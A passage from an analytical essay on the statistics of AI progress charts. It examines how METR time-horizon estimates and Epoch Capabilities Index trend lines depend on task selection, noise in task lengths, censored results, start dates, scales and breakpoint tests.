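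Another option is to compare all models only on the tasks that remain valid for every model. Epoch AI (2026) plans to do this for FrontierMath Erdős once solutions start to enter training data. It can leave out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and recalculate every model's score on the rest. The comparison stays fair, but the set of problems shrinks over time and the standard errors grow.

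Publishers should also keep old versions of their tests and scores available. Epoch AI still has the first version of FrontierMath online, with a dated log of changes. METR shows the TH1 and TH1.1 series separately, publishes its data and code, and lists the date of each update. Readers can then check whether the data available at the time supported a claim, and whether a new record or a change in slope came from the models or from a revision. If an analyst has neither a recalculated series nor a reliable way to link editions, the results from each edition belong on separate, unconnected lines.

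## Measurements near the top of a test's range

A test measures a model's ability most precisely when the model passes some tasks and fails others at many levels of difficulty. A very strong model passes almost everything, so the estimate of its ability depends on a few hard tasks and on the curve the analyst fits. METR's time-horizon estimates reached this point in early 2026. The TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated and said longer tasks were needed.

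METR's curve for each model has two parameters, the 50% horizon h and the slope β. Very different pairs of values can predict almost the same results on the tasks in the suite:

| Task length | Success rate if h = 12 hours, β = 0.8 | Success rate if h = 24 hours, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 87% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 44% | 56% |
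| 64 hours | 21% | 36% |

The two curves stay within 4 points of each other up to four hours and are 12 points apart at 16 hours. With 31 long tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so we can hardly distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one with this suite.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Lee gives the 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

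### Failures on easy tasks

Failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's estimated horizon. In the table above, the probability of failing a one-minute task is 0.5% on the first curve and 1.3% on the second, which has a 24-hour horizon. The failure is 2.4 times as likely on the second curve, while a success on a 16-hour task is only 1.27 times as likely. One failure on a trivial task favours the longer horizon almost as much as four successes on 16-hour tasks. The logistic curve can only allow for failures on easy tasks by becoming shallower, which lengthens a very strong model's 50% horizon, as METR's penalty term did.

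AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. Barry, writing for METR in March 2026, tested how much this matters for Opus 4.6. He changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, then fitted the curve again. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The slope implied by the two horizons rose from about 0.6 to over 0.9. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the top of the suite's range.

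### Other curves and other tasks

Barry also tried about ten alternative ways of fitting the results. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that a model always has some chance of failing. Another uses a curve with much thicker tails, so a few surprising failures affect the fit less. A third minimises squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, which limits the influence of predictions close to 0 or 100%. The simplest uses no formula for the curve and averages the success rates on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2.

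To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the missing family. The most accurate method gave every model the same slope. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, which seems to add more noise than information. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over 8 hours.

The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of curve. METR keeps most of its tasks private but has published about 15% of them, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When Barry used only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

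Such a drop could mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems in Anthropic's own tests, so it may just be good at them. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always pass, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. So a handful of the 228 tasks accounts for most of a difference of nearly five hours.

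### Errors in the lengths of tasks

The length of a task is also an estimate. Barry compared several people's times on the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. METR's researchers had estimated the lengths of tasks that nobody had completed, and about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of 4.

These errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, for the same reason that the best of several scores is usually too high. Suppose the true lengths centre on one hour, with about two thirds of them between 8 minutes and 7 hours. If a researcher estimates that a task takes 16 hours, and the errors are as large as Barry found, the task's true length is as likely to be below 9 hours as above. The researcher would therefore overestimate the horizon of a model that passes half of such tasks.

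As a simple check, Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. The long horizons therefore don't depend on a few tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated.

He also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds further random errors to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extends the pattern backwards to an error of zero. If λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already present, Barry assumes that

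horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(bλ).

Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise and gives a corrected horizon equal to the observed horizon times e^(−b). For Opus 4.6, adding the same amount of noise again lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on average, so the correction divides 12 hours by 1.57 and gives 7 hours 38 minutes. Individual simulations ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Corrections based on those extremes would shorten the horizon by between 0 and 60%.

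The correction brings the different curves closer together. The uncorrected values below follow from Barry's corrected values and percentage changes:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Success rates multiplied by 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
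| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

Barry advises against relying on the exact numbers but suggests that accounting for noise could reduce the standard estimate by 25–40%. Applying the correction to private tasks alone gives an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes, near the bottom of the interval.

Barry concludes that reasonable choices mostly leave the horizon inside its wide interval, and that task selection is a larger source of uncertainty than the statistics. But most of his changes lower the 12-hour estimate, so it is more likely to be too high than too low. The changes also affect the latest models most. For example, he found that noise in task lengths had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. A cut from 12 hours to 7.6 equals about 12 weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days, and would affect only the end of the trend.

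Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, but someone who fails after six hours of work also provides evidence that the task is long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A co-author of the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR, explains that METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If some of the failures are informative, counting them would offset part of Barry's reduction.

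ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the trend would be too flat.

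### A horizon of at least 16 hours

In May 2026 METR published a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. Here the limit is 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. But the true horizon could still be shorter than 16 hours, as the lower end of the interval shows, because a different selection of tasks might have given a lower estimate.

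Mythos Preview's interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's, although Mythos Preview is higher on the scale. That does not make it a better measurement, because METR's bootstrap resamples the same tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and cannot measure how the model would do on longer ones.

Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the result as success on some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours. That is a much weaker claim, because Opus 4.6 would already pass about 46% of 16-hour tasks, according to its fitted curve.

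An analyst who plots Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours may create a false slowdown. Suppose a new model comes out every four months, and the true horizons are 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. If the suite cannot measure above 16 hours, the plotted values are 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16. A least-squares fit to their logarithms gives a doubling time of eight months, although the true doubling time is four months.

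Dropping the model causes a different error, because it excludes results for being too high. Suppose four models come out at about the same time with horizons of 8, 12, 20 and 30 hours. Their geometric mean is 15.5 hours. If the analyst drops the two above 16 hours, the geometric mean of the other two is 9.8 hours. Dropping Mythos Preview would also remove a chart's best evidence of progress after Opus 4.6.

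A better method uses only the information the censored result contains. Let L be the logarithm of the trend line's value on a model's release date, and s the typical scatter around the line, including measurement error. An ordinary result with logarithm y contributes

φ((y − L)/s) / s

to the likelihood, where φ is the normal density. A result of "at least 16 hours" contributes the probability of a value above 16 hours,

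1 − Φ((log 16 − L)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If s is half a doubling, that probability is 2% for a line that passes through 8 hours on the release date, 50% for 16 hours, 98% for 32 hours and almost 100% for 64 hours. The result is strong evidence against a slow trend, but it cannot distinguish a fast trend from a very fast one. On a chart, an arrow pointing up from 16 hours would show this better than a dot.

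Some analysts instead estimate long horizons from another index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He also describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These predictions assume that the relationship continues beyond the range of the tasks. A gain of 15 index points multiplies the predicted horizon by 8 if each doubling takes five points, but by 5.7 if it takes six.

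### Objections to the task sample

Well before Mythos Preview, critics had complained that there were too few long tasks. The original suite, TH1, contained only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, the range where most frontier progress took place in 2025. If a model passes half of 14 independent tasks, its success rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was just under an hour. There were only six tasks of two to four hours, and it had failed all of them.

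A co-author of the original paper accepts that the suite lacks tasks longer than two hours and that this is becoming a problem. He says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But he defends the long-run slope, arguing that because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

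The arithmetic supports him for the full trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, so if METR overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of 2 and the shortest not at all, the error would be one doubling in 13. The same error matters far more over a short period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1 grew from 56 to 289 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. If the factor of overestimation doubled within that range, it would account for over 40% of the apparent growth. Tom Cunningham, the co-author's colleague at METR, raised a similar concern. Most of the longer tasks have no recorded human completion times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

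The critics also pointed out that METR had published the topics of its tasks, which would help developers train models for them. Barry's comparison of private and public tasks is partly reassuring, since most models' 50% horizons hardly changed without the public tasks, but it cannot rule out that developers train on similar tasks. The co-author acknowledges this difficulty, which arises because developers can turn any automatically graded task into a training exercise.

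*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions METR's assumption that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to fit a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small gain in ability can lengthen a model's horizon many times over. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new estimates also predicted results better in cross-validation.

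Other objections concern what people infer from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The METR co-author also rejects that inference. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, and METR's tasks are more self-contained and better defined than many real tasks.

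Naam argues that automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks and so exaggerates what AI can do in real research. From figures published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that their models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks that take people about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 15 and 27 times as long as those tasks. Some of this gap may come from differences in how METR and the companies measure human time. METR's reference person is new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster. Naam himself estimates the gap at 33-fold and 41-fold, but he compares the companies' data with horizons predicted from the ECI, not horizons measured by METR.

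### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new suite, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, gives the results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which is close to the recent pace on TH1.1 but faster than the long-run pace in the original paper.

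Longer tasks help because the analyst no longer has to guess where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 20-hour tasks. The logits are 0.85 and −0.41, so on a logarithmic scale the curve crosses zero about 68% of the way from 4 to 20 hours:

h = 4 hours × 5^0.68 ≈ 12 hours.

With only the four-hour result, the horizon would have depended entirely on the assumed slope.

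However, the new estimate depends on the estimated lengths of the long tasks. If the tasks labeled as 20 hours actually take 10, the same success rates give a horizon of about 7.4 hours. Such errors are hard to avoid because timing several skilled people on tasks that take days is expensive. Fithian recommends interpreting time horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, especially as suites add longer tasks.

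Longer tasks do not solve the problem of measuring very high reliability. One of the original paper's co-authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, and every estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

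It is also unclear what a horizon of several months or years would mean. Most human projects of that length require collaboration, but METR's earlier suites had no tasks in which the AI exchanged messages with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can complete a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do so alone. The co-author says that the existing tasks do not determine which meaning is right.

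## Fitting a trend line to the best results

The slope of a trend line depends on choices that the finished chart rarely shows: which models to include, where to start, which scale to use and, for time horizons, which success rate. Most analysts then fit the line by least squares. If model i came out on date t_i and scored y_i, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages,

slope = Σ(t_i − t̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ(t_i − t̄)².

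The formula gives the most weight to models released far from the average date, so the first and last points on a chart have the most influence.

### Which models to include

For its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways:

- records at release: each model that scored higher than all earlier releases;
- named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants;
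- daily maximum: the best score available on each day, carried forward until the next record;
- daily interpolation: the same series, but with a straight line joining each record to the next.

With the third method, more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The fourth method corrects this by interpolating. Suppose developers' ability rises steadily by 12 points a year. They release one model at the start of each of the first two years, scoring 0 and 12, and then one every two months from the start of the third year, scoring 24, 26, 28 and so on. The daily maximum averages 0 in the first year, 12 in the second and 29 in the third, so the yearly gain seems to rise from 12 points to 17. This happens because the best available score falls far behind developers' ability when releases are rare, and frequent releases narrow that gap. Interpolation gives averages of 6, 18 and 30, a steady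 gain of 12 points a year.

Three of the methods can be applied directly to Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores, which runs to the record set by Claude Fable 5 in June. They give these slopes, in points per year:

| Method | From March 2023 | From September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Records at release | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| Daily maximum | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Daily interpolation | 12.7 | 13.9 |

From March 2023, the daily methods give lower slopes because they count GPT-4's 352 days in the lead as 352 observations instead of one. From September 2024 the methods differ by less than a point. Epoch AI also found that its main conclusions held under all four.

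The advantage of fitting the line to named releases is that models qualify by name rather than by score. GPT-5.1 could be included even though it scored 0.4 points below GPT-5. The drawback is that someone has to decide which releases are minor.

Some models are missing because nobody has published a measurement. In August 2026, METR's time horizons page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. Adding unreleased models can also change the result. The AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, includes internal models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used it to estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

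### Where the line starts

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for the 50% horizon from three start dates. The table below lists them with the doubling time from the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues and the four-month figure that Newsroom America reported in November 2026 for METR's earlier chart.

| Trend in the 50% horizon | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, 2025 paper | 207 days | 3.4 |
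| Since 2019, January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023, January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Since 2024, January 2026 | 89 days | 17 |
| Earlier chart, as reported in November 2026 | about 4 months | about 8 |

The three January figures come from the same table, yet the yearly factor is almost five times as large when the trend line starts in 2024 as when it starts in 2019. Doubling times on the old task suite also shorten with later start dates, from 196 to 165 to 109 days. The change from 89 days to four months is not evidence of a slowdown, because Newsroom America gives no start date for its figure.

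A later start makes the line more relevant to current progress but also less certain. If n models are spread evenly over T years and typically miss the line by s, the standard error of the slope is about

(s / T) × √(12 / n).

Halving the period usually halves the number of models too, and together these changes make the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which is equivalent to growth by a factor of 10.6 to 4.8 a year. METR gave no interval for its 89-day estimate, where one would be most useful.

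Estimates for single years are even less stable. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had estimated 143 days from 2024 models. An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the steepest line also adds a selection effect. A formal test is needed to determine whether a steeper recent line reflects a real change of pace.

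### Which scale

Progress across the same four models can appear to speed up or slow down depending on the vertical axis. This table gives their rates of progress on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test, in both percentage points and logits, and on the ECI.

| Period | Percentage points per year | Logits per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
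| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 4.6 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 | 62 | 3.3 | 18.9 |

Progress was faster in the second period than in the first on all three scales, by a factor of 17 in percentage points, 3 in logits and 5.5 on the ECI. In the third period it slowed on the first two scales and sped up a little on the ECI. The scales differ partly because the ECI draws on many tests. The logits also depend heavily on GPT-4's score of 1%. If GPT-4 had scored 2%, the logit rate for the first period would be 1.0 instead of 1.6.

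Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale can settle questions such as whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. Answering them requires a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. He thinks every existing measure tracks something related to capability and may distort it.

This objection affects any claim that a trend line is straight or bends, but it does not affect records, because a model that scores highest in percentages also scores highest in logits. A steady slope on the ECI is still a real regularity in ECI scores that later scores can confirm or break, but it does not prove that capability itself grows steadily.

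Conversions between scales have the same limitation. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. This is close to METR's 131 days for the 50% horizon since 2023, but it is not independent confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

### Which success rate

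On METR's curve, the logarithms of the 50% and 80% horizons differ by (ln 4) / β, where β is the steepness of the curve. Their trend lines are therefore parallel if β stays the same from model to model. If newer models have shallower curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. METR describes the two trends as very similar and expects the same at higher success rates.

Data from inside one company show how far they can diverge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, from March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each group at the geometric middle of its range and draw METR's curve through the two rates, we get:

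| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The doubling time is about five months at 50% and 19 months at 80%, so a reader who saw only the 50% horizons would get a very different impression of growth. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. But Naam used more of OpenAI's data and also found slow growth at 80%.

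On METR's own tasks, some of the gap between the two horizons may come from the choice of curve. When METR (2026) tried other curves, recent models' two horizons were often closer together.

### A worked example from the ECI

Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. Merging the two series gives a single frontier of 18 records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

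The last 13 records, from o1-mini in September 2024 onwards, are all reasoning models. With dates in years, the top of the slope formula is 48.06 and the bottom is 3.389, so the slope is 14.2 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI reports. The records typically differ from the line by s = 1.16 points. The standard error of the slope is s divided by the square root of 3.389, which is 0.63. With 13 records and two fitted numbers, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.20, so the interval for the slope is 12.8 to 15.6 points a year.

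| First record in the fit | Records | Points per year | 95% interval | Slope without Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 18 | 13.6 | 11.8 to 15.5 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 17 | 15.8 | 14.8 to 16.8 | 15.9 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 | 12.8 to 15.6 | 14.0 |

Dropping the newest record changes the slope by no more than 0.2. Dropping the oldest, GPT-4, raises it from 13.6 to 15.8, which is outside the first interval, and the second interval excludes the slopes in both other rows. GPT-4 came out almost a year before the next record and lies 9 points above the line through all 18, so including it raises the left end of the line and makes the slope flatter. Each interval assumes that its points follow a straight line, and none accounts for the choice of starting point.

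An error in the score of the newest record, Fable 5, would affect the fit more. Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. If its score were 165.8, the slope since September 2024 would be 14.9. If it were 159.3, Fable 5 would not have been a record and would have dropped out of the fit.

### Why the interval is too narrow

Ordinary regression assumes that the points have independent errors, and the daily methods break this assumption most clearly. A standard regression on the 636 daily maximum values from September 2024 to June 2026 gives a 95% interval of 14.5 to 14.9 points a year. That is about seven times narrower than the interval from the 13 records, though the data contain the same 13 models. When Epoch AI checks how stable its results are, it therefore leaves out single models from its release-based data but blocks of neighbouring days, 10% of the series at a time,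 from its daily data.

An error in one record also affects which later models count as records at release. Suppose a model with a true ability of 150 scores 152 by luck. A later model with a true ability of 151 that scores exactly 151 is left out of the fit, even though it is better. The lucky score remains the record until some model beats 152.

Each record is also the highest of many noisy scores, so it tends to be too high. A constant excess would raise the whole line without changing its slope, but the excess grows with the number of contenders, so the slope is too steep when more models compete over time. For example, if each score has a standard error of 2 points and the number of equally good contenders doubles from five to ten over two years, the slope will be about 0.4 points a year too steep.

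Epoch AI allows for errors in the scores by refitting the line to 500 bootstrap versions of the index. For a model released on the same day as Fable 5, ordinary regression gives a 90% prediction interval of 159.6 to 164.3, while Epoch AI's method gives 158.9 to 166.9, which is 1.7 times as wide. The wider interval still doesn't account for uncertainty in Epoch AI's choice of start date or its division of models into reasoning and other models.

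### Errors that all models share

When models are tested on the same tasks, their horizon estimates share some errors. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor shifts every point equally on a logarithmic scale, so it does not change the slope of the trend line.

Suppose two models are two years apart and their horizons differ by six doublings, which gives a doubling time of 122 days. Suppose also that each horizon has a standard error of one doubling. If the errors are independent, the gap between the horizons has a standard error of √2, or 1.41 doublings, and the 95% interval for the doubling time is 83 to 226 days. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap falls to √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8), or 0.63 doublings, and the interval narrows to 101 to 153 days, even though either horizon alone could still be wrong by a factor of almost four.

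To measure this, an analyst has to redraw the tasks and refit every model on the same redrawn set. The analyst cannot simply combine METR's published intervals for single models, because METR bootstraps each model separately.

An error does not cancel out when it affects some models more than others. Although all the models take the same suite, each model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability. GPT-4's horizon of under four minutes depends mainly on tasks that take a person minutes, while the horizons of recent models depend on tasks that take hours. The earliest and latest models on the trend therefore have fewer errors in common than neighbouring models do. For example, the move to TH1.1 lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised those of recent models.

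Several known errors in METR's horizons tilt the line in this way. The penalty term in the old software, failures on very easy tasks and errors in task lengths all lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models most. If correcting such errors shortens the newer model's horizon in the example by 35%, the gap falls from 6 doublings to 5.4 and the doubling time rises from 122 to 136 days. Over a single year with three doublings, the same correction would raise it to 153 days. When models share errors, METR's long-run slope is therefore more trustworthy than its individual horizons, but a slope fitted to the last year or two has much less of this advantage.

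### What to ask for beside a trend line

A published trend line should come with the date, score and uncertainty interval of every plotted model, and the version of the benchmark used. The analyst should state the rule for including models and list notable models that nobody tested. The analyst should also give a reason for the start date other than how the chart looks, and report the slopes from an earlier and a later start date. Readers should also see the slope fitted without the first point and the slope fitted without the last.

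A report on time horizons should show the 50% and 80% lines together. Plotting a benchmark score on a second scale will show whether a bend in the line is more than an effect of the axis. Analysts should state which errors the slope's interval covers, including whether they resampled the tasks or only measured how far the points scatter around the line. Outsiders cannot make all these checks for the AECI. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions.

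## Testing whether progress has sped up or slowed

A new model well above the trend line may mean that progress has sped up, but other explanations produce the same picture. One equation covers most of them. If y is the score (or the logarithm of a time horizon), t the date and T the date of a possible break, then

y = a + bt + J × (1 if t ≥ T, otherwise 0) + c × max(0, t − T) + error.

Here b is the old slope, J is a one-off jump, c is a lasting change in slope, and T is the breakpoint. If progress jumped once and then went on as before, c is zero. If the pace changed, the ratio of the new slope to the old is (b + c) / b. If the new model is an outlier, J and c are both zero and the model's error term is large, either because the score was lucky or because that one model was unusually good. Continuous acceleration has no breakpoint and needs a curved trend, for instance one with an added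 t² term.

### What a few new models can tell

Suppose a trend rises by 14 points a year, single results typically miss it by 2 points, and a new model lands 6 points above it. The explanations predict that later models will stand this far above the old line:

| Explanation | New model | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-off jump | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
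| Pace doubled about five months earlier | 6 | 9.5 | 13 | 20 |
| Continuous acceleration since a year earlier | 6 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 24 |

The next model's score will usually show whether a result was an outlier. A one-off jump, a doubled pace and a continuous acceleration are much harder to tell apart. If the pace has doubled and the first two models score exactly as expected, at 6 and 9.5 points above the trend line, a one-off jump of 7.75 points also fits, because it misses each score by 1.75 points, which is less than the ordinary scatter. If a third model then scores 13 points above the line, the best-fitting jump is 9.5 points, which misses the first and third scores by 3.5 points each. Chance alone would produce misses that large about 5% of the time, so the third score only begins to count against a jump. The scores expected from a doubled pace and from a continuous acceleration stay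 within half a point of each other for six months.

An estimate of the new slope from three models spaced three months apart is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.7 points a year. Even if the analyst knew the old slope exactly, a test at the usual 5% level would detect a doubling of the pace about 70% of the time and a 40% speed-up only about one time in six.

Time horizons are even noisier. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. With a doubling time of four months, the expected growth was a factor of 1.4, so the horizon grew by half a doubling more than expected. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, spans almost four doublings. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact.

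### Searching for the break

To test for a change of slope on a date chosen in advance, an analyst can divide c by its standard error and square the result. In a long series without a real break, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. But analysts seldom choose the date in advance. They look at the chart, or let software try every date, and report the break that fits best, which makes a statistic above 3.84 more likely even when there is no real break.

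The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 how much higher the threshold must be when an analyst searches for the break point. For a break in one quantity, with a search over the middle 70% of the series, it rises from 3.84 to 8.85. An analyst who searched this way with the old threshold would find a break in roughly 40% of long series that had none. Andrews's figures assume a long series without a built-in trend. For a dozen records on a sloping line, simulation is safer. The analyst generates thousands of artificial series that follow a straight line with realistic scatter, searches each one for its best break, and counts how often that break is stronger than the one in the real data.

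The table below uses the Epoch Capabilities Index as an example. It covers the 13 records from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the slope of the trend line can change, without a jump in the line itself, on six different dates.

| Date of the change | Points per year before | Points per year after | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2024 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
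| April 16, 2025 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| August 7, 2025 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| October 7, 2025 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| December 11, 2025 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| February 5, 2026 | 13.4 | 19.9 | 3.2 |

With so few records, the test statistic must exceed 4.96 for a change in the rate of progress to be statistically significant at a date chosen in advance. The highest value for any date is 4.1, in late October 2025, which falls short even before correcting for the search across dates. A speed-up is still possible, because the 95% interval for a change on October 7 runs from a slowdown of 0.5 points a year to a speed-up of 9.5. The test is just as weak at detecting slowdowns and would probably miss a drop from 14 points a year to 10.

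Another way to allow for the search is to charge for it. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each fitted number:

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of points, RSS the sum of the squared misses and k the number of fitted values, including the break date. The lower total wins. For the 13 records, a straight line scores 6.7 and the best bent line 7.4, so the criterion keeps the straight line. If the series starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, a line with a bend in April 2024 wins easily, with 22.9 against 45.8.

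### Epoch AI's tests

Epoch AI had found a bend at the same point in a longer series, which extended the index back to December 2021. It fitted a line in two pieces, which rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizons showed a similar pattern, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI warns that its index values from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and these values help determine the slower slope.

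Neither date is precise. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in the index. Those models could still explain the break, because if scores jumped in September, a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start bending earlier to reach the higher scores.

In its April 2026 study Epoch AI set the possible shapes against each other. It took the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index that it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. To each it fitted eight curves:

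- a single straight line;
- separate lines for reasoning and other models;
- a line with at most one bend, chosen by BIC;
- a line with a slowly growing slope (a logarithmic term);
- a quadratic;
- a power law;
- an exponential;
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

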